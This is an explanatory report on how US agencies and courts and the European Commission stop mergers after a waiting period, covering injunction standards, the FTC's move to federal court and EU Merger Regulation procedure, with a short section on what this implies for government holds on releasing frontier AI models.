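# Court injunction or agency prohibition: who can stop a merger after the waiting period, and what this means for AI release holds

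## Waiting periods and the power to stop a merger

Merger control is the branch of competition law under which governments review company mergers and stop those likely to harm competition. In both the United States and the European Union, firms that plan a large merger must notify the authorities and then wait before closing the deal so that officials can study it. This waiting period only delays the merger, and the two systems differ in who can stop it. The US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), must persuade a federal judge to block it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can ban a merger by its own decision, which the firms may then challenge in court. Legislators who want AI developers to wait before releasing a powerful new model would have to choose between these arrangements or combine them.

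### Why merging firms have to wait

Since 1914 the Clayton Act has outlawed mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but for six decades no general law made firms wait for a review before closing. The agencies therefore often sued after the two businesses had already combined their plants and staff. Representative Peter Rodino compared separating them to trying to "unscramble an omelet", according to the FTC's history of the reform. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The act requires firms to notify both agencies of large deals and then wait before closing them.

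The treaty that founded the European Economic Community in 1957 contained no merger rules, and its general competition articles fitted mergers badly. Under the Court of Justice's *Continental Can* judgment of 1973, a firm could break the law by buying a rival to strengthen a dominant position it already held. Max-EuP 2012's encyclopedia entry *Merger Control* (2012) points out that complete merger control also had to cover mergers that create such a position. After sixteen years of negotiation, national ministers agreed on the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 4064/89* (1989), which introduced prior notice and a temporary suspension of the deal. Its successor, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), is the EU Merger Regulation in force today.

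The American waiting period normally lasts 30 days from filing, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. If an agency demands more documents during that time (a "second request"), the wait continues until 30 days after the firms have supplied them. The European wait lasts until the Commission clears the deal, and the deadlines apply to the Commission's review. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review (Phase I) and, if that leaves serious doubts, a further 90 working days for an in-depth review (Phase II). Both periods can be longer in some circumstances.

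### The legal tools, through one invented merger

Suppose Alder and Birch, two makers of insulin pumps, agree to merge. Both sell in the United States and Europe, and officials in both places conclude that the merger would raise prices.

In Washington, the FTC takes the case. The waiting period is about to end and the firms intend to close the merger the next day, so the FTC asks a federal court for a **temporary restraining order**, which stops them from closing for days or weeks until a judge can hold a hearing. At the hearing, the FTC asks for a **preliminary injunction**, which stops the merger until the full case is over. The FTC can try the full case outside that court in a Part 3 proceeding, a trial before the agency's own administrative law judge, with appeal to its commissioners.

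A real dispute took much the same course in 1978. Rhinechem, a subsidiary of the German chemical company Bayer, signed a contract on August 25 to buy a pigments business, with closing planned for August 30. The FTC issued its own complaint on the day of signing and sued to freeze the sale. On October 20 the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *FTC v. Rhinechem Corp* (1978), granted a preliminary injunction to last through the FTC's proceeding and any later appeal. The judge left it to the FTC to decide first whether the purchase was lawful. But the seller had already told him that it would abandon the sale if he granted the order. A temporary freeze can therefore end a deal permanently. Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, regarded an abandoned merger as being as good as a permanent injunction.

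If the Department of Justice had taken the Alder and Birch case, it would have needed a court for the last step too. To block a deal, the department must obtain a final injunction from a federal district court, according to Mondaq's practitioners' guide *Merger Control 2024* (2024). This **permanent injunction** is a court order, issued after a full trial, that forbids the conduct for good.

In Brussels, the Commission finishes Phase II and declares the merger "incompatible with the common market". This is an **administrative prohibition**, a binding ban that an agency issues without first asking a court. If Alder and Birch close anyway, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their turnover and order them to separate.

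The firms can still ask for **judicial review**, in which a court checks whether an agency's decision was lawful and properly supported. According to *Practicalities & Pitfalls of Interim Measures by EU Courts* (2023), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, they would start in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and could appeal to the Court of Justice only on points of law. Winning would remove the ban but would not clear the merger. The Council of the European Union's 2004 rules require the Commission to examine the deal again after an annulment, in light of current market conditions.

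### Four separate questions

The difference between the American and European systems involves four questions, and a legislature can answer each independently. Summarizing the difference as judges in America and regulators in Europe treats them as one.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the merger may go ahead? | A federal judge in Justice Department cases; the FTC's commissioners after a Part 3 proceeding, subject to appeal | The Commission, subject to judicial review |
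| Who must go to court? | The agency, to stop the deal | The firms, to overturn a ban |
| Does the deal stay frozen while the dispute runs? | Only if a judge orders it or the firms agree to wait | Yes, in general |
| What happens if the authority says nothing? | The firms may close, but an agency may still sue later | The law treats the deal as cleared |

In Europe, the Commission has "sole jurisdiction" over these merger decisions, subject to review by the Court of Justice. In the United States, the FTC's commissioners can also rule against a merger themselves, at the end of a Part 3 proceeding, but in practice they depend on a court to keep the deal from closing before then. The FTC's guidance, *Premerger Notification and the Merger Review Process*, says that firms can close when the waiting period ends unless the agency has taken action that results in a court order.

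**Who must go to court.** The party that has to sue must prepare its case by a deadline and bears the consequences if it loses. An American agency that is not ready in time cannot stop the closing. Under the European rules, firms that do nothing remain bound. Judges still have a role in European merger control. In *A Simple Guide to the EC Merger Regulation*, Parisi (2007), then the FTC's counsel for European competition affairs, counted 20 prohibitions by the Commission up to that time and appeals against more than half of them.

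Much of the case for the HSR Act rested on the need to keep deals from closing while the government reviewed them. From 1969 the FTC required large firms to report planned acquisitions, but it had no authority to make them wait. Baer recalled that firms then had no reason to provide information quickly and a strong incentive to close. By his account, the government challenged 167 mergers between 1956 and 1971 and asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50. He took the other 117 to be deals that the agencies had detected too late. That count is probably too high, since officials may have known about some before they closed but chosen not to seek an order or lacked the time to prepare one.

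The evidence on what happened after closing is stronger. El Paso Natural Gas bought a pipeline company that was trying to enter its California market. The government needed 17 years to undo the purchase, ten of them after the Supreme Court had ordered a sale "without delay". One estimate put El Paso's profit from the acquired company at $10 million a year during that time. A study by Professor Elzinga, which Baer also cited, rated 90% of the remedies in such cases unsuccessful or deficient. Only four cases had good outcomes, and in three of them the government had stopped the merger before it closed.

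A law can freeze a merger without giving the agency the final decision. According to the Cato Institute's *Premerger Notification*, the bill that Senators Hart and Scott introduced in March 1975 would have frozen a merger as soon as the government certified to a federal court that the public interest required delay, leaving its legality to be decided later. Under the current U.S. Code, filing a similar certificate with a motion for a preliminary injunction only gets the case assigned to a judge quickly. By contrast, the first European merger regulation, which the Council of the European Communities adopted in 1989, gave the Commission the power to decide but provided for suspension only "for a limited period", which the Commission could extend.

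The present EU rules close that gap. Companies cannot complete a merger until it is cleared. In a public takeover bid, however, the bidder may buy the shares before clearance if it notifies the Commission without delay and generally does not vote them. Challenging a ban in court does not lift it either. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2016), actions before the Court "shall not have suspensory effect", although the Court may suspend a decision if it considers that circumstances require it. Alder and Birch would therefore remain apart throughout their appeal. In the United States, they could merge while the FTC's case was still pending if the judge refused the preliminary injunction.

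In both the American and European systems, a deal can generally go ahead if the authority does nothing by the deadline. The American waiting period expires automatically at 11:59 p.m. on the thirtieth day, and the firms receive no formal notice of clearance, according to Chambers' legal guide *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Most reported deals end this way. A federal court found in February 2026 that 92% prompt no investigation or further request from the agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). In Europe, the Commission owes the firms a decision in every case, and if it fails to make one in time, the law treats the deal as cleared. Parisi traced the strict deadlines to national governments that doubted whether the Commission would act in time.

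In both the US and the EU, a merger can go ahead if the authority does not act in time, though the later consequences differ. An American agency that let a deal through may still challenge it years later, but the Congressional Research Service describes such cases as rare. Firms in either system cannot wait out the deadline by withholding documents. A US court can extend the waiting period until they have substantially complied with the agency's request for information, and the European Commission can suspend its own deadlines when a firm's conduct forces it to demand information by formal decision. The important differences between the systems are who decides, who has to sue and whether the deal stays on hold in the meantime.

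### The same choice for AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A release hold is a fixed period that a developer must wait after notifying a government of a new model before releasing it. The government would examine the model during this period, much as the antitrust agencies examine a merger during theirs, and the developer could release the model when the period ended if the government had not objected. A rule that barred release until the government approved it would be a licensing system, which is more restrictive.

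When a hold ends and the government still objects, the difficult question is whether it must persuade a judge to impose a ban or can impose one itself. This question has mattered in practice since the US government held back AI models in 2026.

Merger law would need adjusting to fit AI release holds. A court can order merged firms to separate, however slowly and unsatisfactorily, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot call back the copies. Even a one-day gap between the end of the hold and a judge's order could therefore defeat the hold's purpose. Delay also harms the developer more than it harms many merging firms, because a model that waits a year for a verdict may be obsolete by then. The pigments seller in 1978 gave up its sale over a temporary order, and a developer could likewise lose most of a model's value before any court had ruled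 on whether the government was right. Much therefore depends on how fast judges and agencies can act and how often each gets the decision wrong.

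## How US agencies stop a merger in court

An American agency that objects to a merger must go to court before the waiting period ends or get the firms to promise not to close. Most disputes end without a lawsuit because the agency drops its investigation, or the firms sell the overlapping business or abandon the deal. In his notes for a Georgetown University merger law course, *Unit 3B. Merger Antitrust Litigation*, Collins (2026) describes a negotiated settlement as the typical result for a problematic merger.

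### From the vote to the ruling

FTC commissioners vote on whether to sue. They need only "reason to believe" that the merger would break the law, which months of investigation have usually given them by then. Justice Department prosecutors act under the Attorney General's direction. Either agency then files a complaint in a federal district court, explaining which market the merger would harm and asking the judge to block the deal.

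A temporary restraining order stops the firms from closing while the judge reads the complaint. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can add another 14 for good cause. The agency rarely has to argue for one, because merging firms almost always agree not to close until the judge has ruled, and usually for five business days after that. Collins explains that judges dislike deciding emergency motions when the two sides could have agreed on a schedule, and the same judge will later decide whether to block the deal. In 2023, Microsoft and Activision did not agree to wait, and the judge froze their deal.

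Without the extra days after the ruling, firms can close a merger before an appeals court can stop it. In December 1980 the FTC sued to stop Weyerhaeuser, a forest products company, from buying an Oregon mill from its competitor Menasha. The district judge heard five days of testimony and refused to block the purchase on March 25, 1981. The FTC asked him to hold the deal while it appealed, or for 72 hours, or even just until the next morning. He refused every request. The FTC's lawyers got their emergency motion to the appeals court in less than three hours, and the court granted a temporary stay about seventy minutes later, but the firms had closed the deal before the motion arrived. Ginsburg (1981), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Weyerhaeuser Company*, recounts that in April a panel of the appeals court ordered the firms to undo the merger, and that by September they still had not done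 so.

Congress had considered closing this gap with the automatic freeze in Hart and Scott's 1975 bill. The HSR Act kept a similar certificate but not the freeze. Under 15 U.S.C. 18a(f), the agency files the certificate together with a motion for a preliminary injunction. The chief judge of the district court must then immediately notify the chief judge of the regional appeals court, who picks a district judge to handle the whole case. The clause sets no deadline for a ruling and does not stop the firms from completing the merger.

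An automatic freeze would have let officials end many mergers without proving anything, because few deals survive a long wait. Leaving the freeze to a judge protects the firms from that, but during the hours when the deal could close, the agency then depends on the judge to order a freeze or on the firms' promise not to close.

The FTC has sometimes relied on foreign law to keep a merger on hold. Collins reports that the agency has increasingly started a Part 3 proceeding but put off asking a federal court for an injunction for as long as another country's merger rules prevented the firms from closing. The firms generally dislike this because a federal judge would rule much sooner.

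Once the deal is on hold, both sides prepare for a hearing. The agency has a head start because it has been collecting documents and testimony since the firms notified it of the deal, whereas the firms cannot compel evidence from competitors and customers until the agency sues. The FTC therefore used to push for an early hearing, which left the firms less time to catch up. Federal judges in Washington, D.C. usually hear three to six days of live testimony, and judges elsewhere have largely followed them. In Justice Department cases, the two sides normally agree to combine the preliminary hearing with the full trial, so that the judge decides once. The FTC long refused to do this because it wanted to hold the full trial itself.

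The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction ruling immediately. The appeals court decides questions of law afresh but accepts the judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. In 2016, appeals courts reversed two judges who had refused to stop hospital mergers, one in Pennsylvania and one near Chicago, and the hospitals abandoned both deals. In 2024, an appeals court froze Novant's purchase of hospitals from Community Health Systems only while the FTC's appeal was pending, but that was enough to make the parties abandon the deal.

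State attorneys general can sue to block a merger even if the federal agencies decide not to. Twelve of them sued in July 2026 to block the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department had declined to challenge it, and the court has set the trial for March 2, 2027. Customers and competitors can also sue, but they seldom do because a merger case is very expensive to bring and there are no damages to win before the deal closes.

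### The legal tests for an injunction

A judge rules on a preliminary injunction before anyone has fully proved that the merger is unlawful. The ordinary test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The party asking for the injunction must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

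The Justice Department's merger cases fall under this test, but only its first part matters much in practice. Courts presume irreparable harm when the government shows that a merger is probably illegal, or they don't require it at all. Collins knows of no merger case in which the agency showed that it would probably win but the judge refused an injunction because of the harm to the firms' private interests. The department therefore needs to show a reasonable probability of winning at trial.

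Section 13(b) of the FTC Act sets a separate test for the FTC. Before Congress added this section in 1973, the agency had to ask an appeals court for emergency help under a general statute, the All Writs Act, and convince it that an order to undo the merger later would be practically useless. Section 13(b) lets the FTC go to a district court instead. A judge may grant the injunction if, "weighing the equities and considering the Commission's likelihood of ultimate success", it would be in the public interest. The equities are the benefits and hardships an injunction would bring to the firms and the public.

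Congress meant this test to be easier to satisfy than the ordinary one. The members of the House and Senate who settled the final text wrote that the traditional requirements suited private lawsuits and were not appropriate for an agency enforcing a federal statute. They also wanted judges to exercise "independent judgment". The main question in the Weyerhaeuser appeal was how to reconcile these two aims. The FTC argued that a judge who thought the agency would probably win had to block the merger almost automatically. Ginsburg, writing for a two-to-one majority, disagreed. The FTC did not have to prove irreparable harm, and showing that it would probably win weighed heavily in favor of an injunction. But the judge still had to consider what the public and the firms would lose if that prediction turned out to be wrong. Harm to the firms alone could never justify refusing an injunction.

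Other courts went further in the FTC's favor. In a 1984 case against Warner Communications, a federal appeals court held that the agency meets its burden by raising questions "so serious, substantial, difficult and doubtful" that they deserve thorough study, first by the FTC and then by an appeals court. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., used the same formula in *FTC v. Heinz* (2001), which concerned a merger of two baby food makers. The reasoning depends on the FTC's in-house trial. If the commissioners will decide there whether the merger is legal, the federal judge only has to keep the firms apart until they do.

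| Order | Who asks for it | What the agency must show |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction, ordinary test | Justice Department | That it will probably win at trial; courts presume the harm |
| Preliminary injunction, Section 13(b) | FTC | That an order is in the public interest, given the equities and its chance of winning; in many courts, "serious, substantial" questions are enough |
| Permanent injunction | Either agency | That the merger is in fact illegal, on a balance of the evidence |

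Lawyers disagree about how much the easier test has helped the FTC. *Class 4 Homework Assignment* (Collins, 2025), a model memo for students, concludes that it has helped very little. According to the memo, no modern court has blocked a merger on "serious questions" alone, and judges have examined FTC cases about as thoroughly as the Justice Department's. The judge in the FTC's 2018 case against the chemical company Tronox required a "reasonable probability" that the merger would substantially harm competition. In the 2023 case against Meta's purchase of the virtual reality company Within, the judge required more than "mere questions or speculations".

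In December 2023 the FTC stopped IQVIA, a healthcare data company, from acquiring Propel Media, and this case is harder to fit into that account. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether the FTC had defined the market correctly. According to an analysis on the legal news site JD Supra, the judge held that the agency only had to "raise some question" of whether its market was well defined. Market definition often decides a merger case, so this easier standard helps the agency considerably. Collins expects judges with little merger experience to take the "serious questions" wording more literally. He believes that both agencies now avoid suing in Washington, D.C. for this sort of reason, though he concedes that nothing in the public record confirms it. The easier test could decide a close case before an inexperienced judge, though it probably makes little difference before an experienced one.

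The Supreme Court cast doubt on the easier test in June 2024, in *Starbucks v. McKinney*. The case concerned the National Labor Relations Board, which, like the FTC, could ask a federal court for a temporary order while it tried a case itself. The board argued that it needed only a substantial legal theory to get the order. Justice Thomas, writing for eight justices, held that courts must apply the traditional four-part test unless Congress has clearly replaced it, and that the board must clearly show that it is likely to win.

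The FTC's position looks weaker than the labor board's in one way, because Section 13(b) expressly mentions the likelihood of success and the labor statute does not. But the FTC can cite the 1973 conference report, in which the drafters rejected the traditional test. The Court did not rule on the FTC Act, and at least one circuit has kept the older formula so far. Collins lists a 2025 appeals court ruling in the FTC's case against Microsoft among the decisions that follow it.

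### Why a temporary order usually ends the deal

A preliminary injunction is formally temporary, but in merger cases it almost always decides the outcome. Collins knows of no merging firms in the past 40 years that went on to a full trial after a judge preliminarily blocked their deal.

The pattern is consistent across his list of recent FTC cases, which contains 19 attempts to stop a merger before closing that courts ruled on between 2015 and January 2026. Courts eventually granted a preliminary injunction in 13 of them, including the two hospital cases where appeals courts reversed the judge's refusal. In 12 of the 13, the firms abandoned the deal. The exception was Tronox, which settled with the FTC, and in that case the FTC's in-house trial had already finished when the federal judge ruled. In five other cases, the judge refused an injunction and the FTC did not get the refusal overturned.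 All five deals closed, and the FTC dropped its in-house proceedings. The remaining case, Novant's, ended when the appeals court froze the deal.

The main reason is time. According to Collins, an American merger review takes 8 to 12 months, and most deals start to fail if they have not closed within 12 to 18 months of signing. Merger contracts set a date after which either side can withdraw, or threaten to withdraw to renegotiate the price. A company that has just lost a preliminary injunction may have only a few months left before that date. Under the FTC's traditional procedure, it would then face an in-house trial, a decision by largely the same commissioners who voted to sue, and an appeal that could take another year or more. In October 2024, during their case against the mattress maker Tempur Sealy, the FTC's own trial lawyers agreed that a federal court's preliminary ruling "almost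 always obviates the need for further administrative proceedings".

The agencies also usually give up after losing. Since 1980, the Justice Department has not pursued a full trial after a court refused it a preliminary injunction, and the FTC mostly stopped pursuing such trials in 1995. But a refusal is somewhat less final than an injunction. In 2007, a judge let Whole Foods buy a competing grocery chain, and the companies closed the deal. The FTC won its appeal the following year and obtained a settlement that required Whole Foods to sell part of the business.

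Courts could once let a merger go ahead on the condition that the buyer run the disputed business separately until the FTC finished its proceeding. The district judge in the Weyerhaeuser case issued such a "hold separate" order for one mill, and Judge Ginsburg upheld it. She wrote that a preliminary injunction "may kill, rather than suspend" a deal that later turns out to be legal, and noted that the FTC objected only to one mill in a larger purchase. She allowed such orders only where strong equities favored the merger, the disputed business would keep competing in the meantime, and the owner could still sell it later.

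Judge Mikva dissented. He doubted that a mill would compete seriously with the company that owned it, and pointed out that Weyerhaeuser could raise prices by cutting production at its other plants. He also thought judges were badly suited to supervising a business from day to day. His view has largely prevailed in practice. Modern courts regard hold separate orders as inadequate and do not issue them in government merger cases, so the judge at a preliminary hearing must choose between stopping the whole deal and letting it close.

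### The FTC's move to federal court

Until 2025 the FTC normally ran two cases at once, asking a federal judge for a preliminary injunction while it began a Part 3 proceeding. Section 13(b) also lets it seek a permanent injunction in federal court "in proper cases", but it rarely did. It sought one against the drug company Lundbeck over a merger that had already closed, and lost in 2010. In late 2025 the agency sought a permanent injunction against a merger that had not yet closed, and it has since made this its normal practice.

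Henkel, the German manufacturer of Loctite adhesives, signed a contract on April 15, 2025 to buy the competing brand Liquid Nails from the private equity firm American Industrial Partners for $725 million. On December 11, the FTC's two commissioners voted unanimously to sue. Some accounts give the filing date as December 15, the date stamped on the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2025), but the case page in Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Henkel AG & Co. KGaA et al* shows that the agency first filed on December 11 under a different case number.

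The FTC argued that Loctite and Liquid Nails were by far the two biggest brands of construction adhesive in American home improvement stores. Only one other brand, Gorilla Glue, had gained even limited shelf space there in the past decade. The companies replied in January that the agency would not be able to show any harm to competition. They had agreed to a temporary restraining order that barred them from closing until the eighth day after any judgment in their favor. The order would have given the FTC a week to seek help from an appeals court before the deal closed, a chance the Weyerhaeuser judge had denied it.

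The US District Court for the Southern District of New York tried the case over seven days. On August 14, 2026, 246 days after the first filing and 16 months after the companies had signed, the judge permanently blocked the deal. She found that it would violate the Clayton Act and the FTC Act, according to MLex's *Henkel enjoined from acquiring A-Paint by US judge* (2026). The FTC (2026) said the ruling marked a "new approach" that makes administrative proceedings unnecessary in such cases.

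In February 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced that the agency would now bring merger challenges directly in federal court and ask the judge for the final decision. The usual description of the FTC as an agency that asks federal courts only for a preliminary injunction is therefore out of date. Cases already under way continued on the old route. In one of them, a judge had granted a preliminary injunction in January 2026 against a purchase by Edwards Lifesciences, and the companies abandoned the deal.

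The FTC made the change for several reasons. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 *Axon* decision, firms facing a Part 3 proceeding have been able to challenge the FTC's structure in a separate federal lawsuit, which the agency's lawyers had to fight alongside the merger case. Going straight to federal court avoids most of that work at a time when the FTC has fewer staff. It also gives firms the same procedure whichever agency reviews their deal. Collins thinks the commissioners would have made the change even without the lawsuits, because they object in principle to an agency under presidential control acting as both prosecutor and judge.

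The change makes the FTC's task harder on paper. It now has to prove that the merger is illegal, whereas before it could try to win by raising serious questions about the merger's legality. The Clayton Act eases this burden somewhat because it already forbids mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, so the FTC does not have to prove that prices will certainly rise.

The rules of evidence are also stricter at a full federal trial. WilmerHale's *The FTC's Henkel/A-Paint Challenge*, a law firm's briefing for clients, explains that Part 3 proceedings admit hearsay if it is relevant, material and reliable, and that the FTC often persuaded federal judges to be similarly lenient about evidence at the preliminary stage. The ordinary federal rules apply at a full trial and may keep out much of what the agency collects during its investigation. The FTC also gives up an advantage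 on appeal, because appeals courts had to accept the commissioners' findings of fact if evidence supported them, and there are no such findings when a judge decides the case.

Lawyers who handle these cases expect the longer schedule to matter more than the higher standard. Hill Wellford, an antitrust partner at Vinson & Elkins, said in ION Analytics' *FTC dropping administrative route likely to lengthen litigation, reopen ‘one agency’ question* that the difference between the two standards had been "collapsing into almost nothing", because judges know that a preliminary injunction probably ends the deal. Rahul Rao, a former deputy director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, expected cases that once took a few months to last several months or even a year. The eight months in Henkel fall within that range.

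The new route gives the firms more time to prepare and lets them negotiate a settlement with the commissioners themselves, who previously had to stay out of such talks because they would later judge the case. But the firms lose the freedom to choose which appeals court reviews a ruling by the commissioners.

William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, called the decision to abandon the administrative process for mergers "a serious mistake". He argued that Congress designed the process to use the FTC's specialized knowledge, and that an FTC that litigates exactly as the Justice Department does will find it harder to explain why the country needs both agencies. Wellford, by contrast, thought firms and politicians would have less reason to attack the FTC once it treated companies as the Justice Department does. David Schwartz, a former FTC litigator, recalled that the administrative process was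 rigorous and in many cases tougher than federal court, because antitrust experts examined the agency's reasoning.

The FTC's internal trials seldom decided whether a pending merger could proceed, which weakens Kovacic's argument from expertise. In almost all of the cases since 2015, the dispute ended with the federal court's ruling, before the commissioners had reached a decision. The FTC mainly gave up the chance to win at an early hearing on an easier standard, which judges were already applying more strictly than its wording suggests.

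A later chairman could restore the old procedure, because Ferguson changed the agency's policy, not the law. Kovacic doubts that a revived Part 3 would command the same respect. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he said, people may wonder how legitimate the commissioners' judgments are if the president can fire them.

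## How the European Commission prohibits a merger

The EU Merger Regulation bars firms from completing a merger until the European Commission clears it, so the Commission never has to go to court before a waiting period runs out. The disadvantage for the firms is that the same institution investigates their merger, raises the objections and makes the decision.

Under the Council of the European Union's merger regulation, the Commission's jurisdiction depends on the firms' turnover, not their nationality. A merger normally falls under the regulation if the firms together have worldwide turnover above €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. Lower thresholds cover some deals spread over three or more member states. If each firm earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state, the national authorities review the deal instead.

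### The powers, article by article

Article 7 imposes the freeze, which covers the whole deal. According to Chambers, the Commission does not let firms close in the rest of the world while they keep the European business separate. This helps explain why the FTC could sometimes rely on foreign law to keep a merger from closing. Firms can ask for an exemption, which the Commission usually grants only if the deal clearly poses no threat to competition and one of the parties would otherwise suffer serious harm, such as bankruptcy. The Commission's merger statistics show 140 exemptions between September 1990 and the end of May 2025. If firms close without permission, the deal's validity depends on whether the Commission later clears it, though the regulation protects people who traded the shares in good faith.

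Under Article 6, the Commission can clear the merger in Phase I, but it must open Phase II if it has "serious doubts". Once Phase II opens, the Commission must end the case with a formal decision unless the firms show that they have abandoned the deal.

Under Article 8, the Commission can clear the merger as it stands, clear it subject to commitments, or prohibit it under Article 8(3). Commitments are promises the firms make to remove the competition problem, usually by selling part of the business. The firms must offer them, because the Commission neither proposes nor imposes them. Alder and Birch, the invented pump makers, might offer to sell Birch's European business to a competitor, and officials would then ask hospitals and rival manufacturers whether the business could survive under its new owner. If the offer does not solve the problem entirely, the Commission must prohibit the whole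 deal.

Under Article 8(4), the Commission can also order firms that have already closed a prohibited merger to dissolve it or sell what they bought. If that cannot restore the earlier situation, the Commission can order any other measure that comes as close as possible to doing so. It had used Article 8(4) only six times by May 2025. The freeze keeps most prohibited mergers from closing, so the Commission needs this power mainly when a bidder has bought shares under the exception for public takeovers or when firms have broken the rules.

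Article 8(5) lets the Commission impose interim measures to protect competition while it is still deciding or while the firms are separating. It can impose them provisionally before hearing the firms, provided it hears them as soon as possible afterwards. Such a provisional order is the closest European counterpart to a temporary restraining order, except that no judge issues it. The Commission used Article 8(5) when the gene-sequencing company Illumina closed its purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail during the review.

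Under Article 14, the Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its turnover for closing too early, closing a prohibited merger or disobeying an order to separate. It can add daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the firm obeys the order. Its largest fine for closing early was the €432 million it imposed on Illumina in 2023, which the Court of Justice later annulled. The telecoms company Altice had to pay €115.5 million after the court slightly reduced its fine.

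The Commission can fine firms up to 1% of turnover for misleading it, and Facebook paid €110 million in 2017 for doing so over its purchase of WhatsApp. The Commission can also revoke a clearance that rested on false information from the firms, and has done so once, in 1999.

### Deadlines

The regulation sets deadlines in working days, counting from the day after the firms submit a complete notification. Phase I lasts 25 days, or 35 if the firms offer commitments or a member state asks to take over the case. Phase II lasts 90 days, or 105 if the firms offer commitments on or after the 55th day. The firms can request extra time once, early in Phase II, and the Commission can extend the period later with their agreement, but these extensions cannot total more than 20 days.

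| Route to a final decision | Phase I | Phase II | Total working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extensions | 25 | 90 | 115 |
| Firms offer late commitments in Phase II | 25 | 105 | 130 |
| Late commitments and the full 20 extra days | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| The same, with a longer Phase I | 35 | 125 | 160 |

The simplest route to a prohibition therefore takes up to 115 working days, or a little over five months, and the longest takes more than seven months. Both can take longer, because the clock stops while the Commission waits for information it has had to demand by formal decision.

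The clock also starts later than the table suggests. The Commission can reject a notification as incomplete, so firms almost always show officials a draft first and wait for a signal that they may file. Chambers reports that these discussions can last many months in complex cases, and that the form can exceed 1,000 pages before annexes. Officials do much of their investigating during this stage, which has no legal deadline. Once the clock starts, a missed deadline clears the merger automatically under Article 10(6), and officials have only narrow powers to reopen the case afterwards.

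### Checks before a prohibition

The Commission has to complete several steps before it can ban a merger. At the end of Phase I it sends the firms a detailed decision explaining its doubts, and they reply in writing. Officials then question customers, competitors and suppliers again. Their answers strongly influence the outcome, and Chambers considers it very difficult to win approval for a merger that customers strongly oppose.

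If the concerns remain, the Commission must issue a **statement of objections**, a written account of the case against the merger. It usually does so around the 40th working day of Phase II. The firms can then inspect the Commission's file, except for other companies' business secrets, and respond in writing and at an oral hearing. The hearing is optional, and firms often decline it, partly because the Commission also invites the companies that complained about them. The Commission can later prohibit the merger only on the basis of objections that the firms have had a chance to answer.

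The firms usually offer their commitments during the same weeks. The deadline is the 65th working day of Phase II, according to the European Commission's *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021), which describes the Commission's procedure to other competition authorities.

National governments comment on the decision through an advisory committee, on which each member state has one or two representatives. The committee normally receives a draft at least ten working days before it meets, so officials need a complete draft ready at least two weeks before the final deadline. The committee can vote on its opinion, which the Commission publishes alongside the decision. The Commission must take "the utmost account" of that opinion but does not have to follow it.

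According to The Global Legal Post's *European Union*, a legal guide, the competition department investigates the case but the College of Commissioners adopts the final decision. The college is a political body with one commissioner from each member state, and most of them are responsible for subjects other than competition. In its procedural template, the Commission calls the effect on competition the sole ground for its review. Chambers accepts that the Commission generally keeps to this, but thinks concerns about employment, energy or growth may have a limited influence when the whole college decides.

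None of these checks gives anyone independent of the Commission the power to refuse the ban. The advisory committee comes closest, but its opinion is not binding. The firms do see the evidence and answer the objections before the decision, and they learn the full case against them within a few months of filing. As in the FTC's Part 3 proceeding, the agency's own leaders cast the final vote, but the Commission's procedure includes no trial.

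### What the Commission has to prove

The legal test is whether a merger would "significantly impede effective competition". Under the 1989 regulation, the Commission also had to find that the merger would create or strengthen a dominant position. The 2004 regulation dropped that requirement because a merger can harm customers even if the merged firm does not dominate its market. For example, two firms that used to win customers from each other may both raise prices once they have the same owner.

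Until 2023, there was a dispute over how certain the Commission must be that a merger would harm competition before prohibiting it. In May 2016 it prohibited the mobile operator Three from buying O2, a deal that would have reduced the number of UK mobile networks from four to three. The General Court annulled the prohibition in 2020. It held that the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition, which it said was a stricter standard than "more likely than not".

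The Court of Justice rejected the stricter standard on July 13, 2023, in *Commission v CK Telecoms*, named after Three's parent company. The Commission has to show that harm is more likely than not. *The General Court must rule once more* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that merger review involves predicting the future, and such predictions cannot meet a particularly high standard of proof. The court also rejected an extra condition that the General Court had set for mergers that do not create a dominant firm, and sent the case back for a new ruling.

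The Commission must meet the same standard to clear a merger as to ban one. According to White & Case's *EU Court of Justice in CK Telecoms sides with the European Commission's approach*, the court found no general presumption in either direction. The Commission must still bring a "cogent and consistent body of evidence", and judges allow it some discretion on economic questions. Merging firms that claim their merger would cut costs and benefit customers have to prove it. According to Chambers, the Commission has never cleared an otherwise harmful merger on that basis alone.

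Lawyers disagreed about the judgment's effect. White & Case expected it to make the Commission more confident about challenging mergers in markets with only a few competitors. VBB's *CK Telecoms* (2023), a note by another law firm, says the judgment restored the status quo, and Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), a post on a competition law blog, likewise says it was not revolutionary. On the standard of proof, the second reading is more convincing because the court mainly removed a requirement that the General Court had added three years earlier.

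The Commission's standard, "more likely than not", is close to the one an American agency must now meet to win a permanent injunction. But the Commission applies the standard to its own investigation and defends its decision in court only if someone challenges it.

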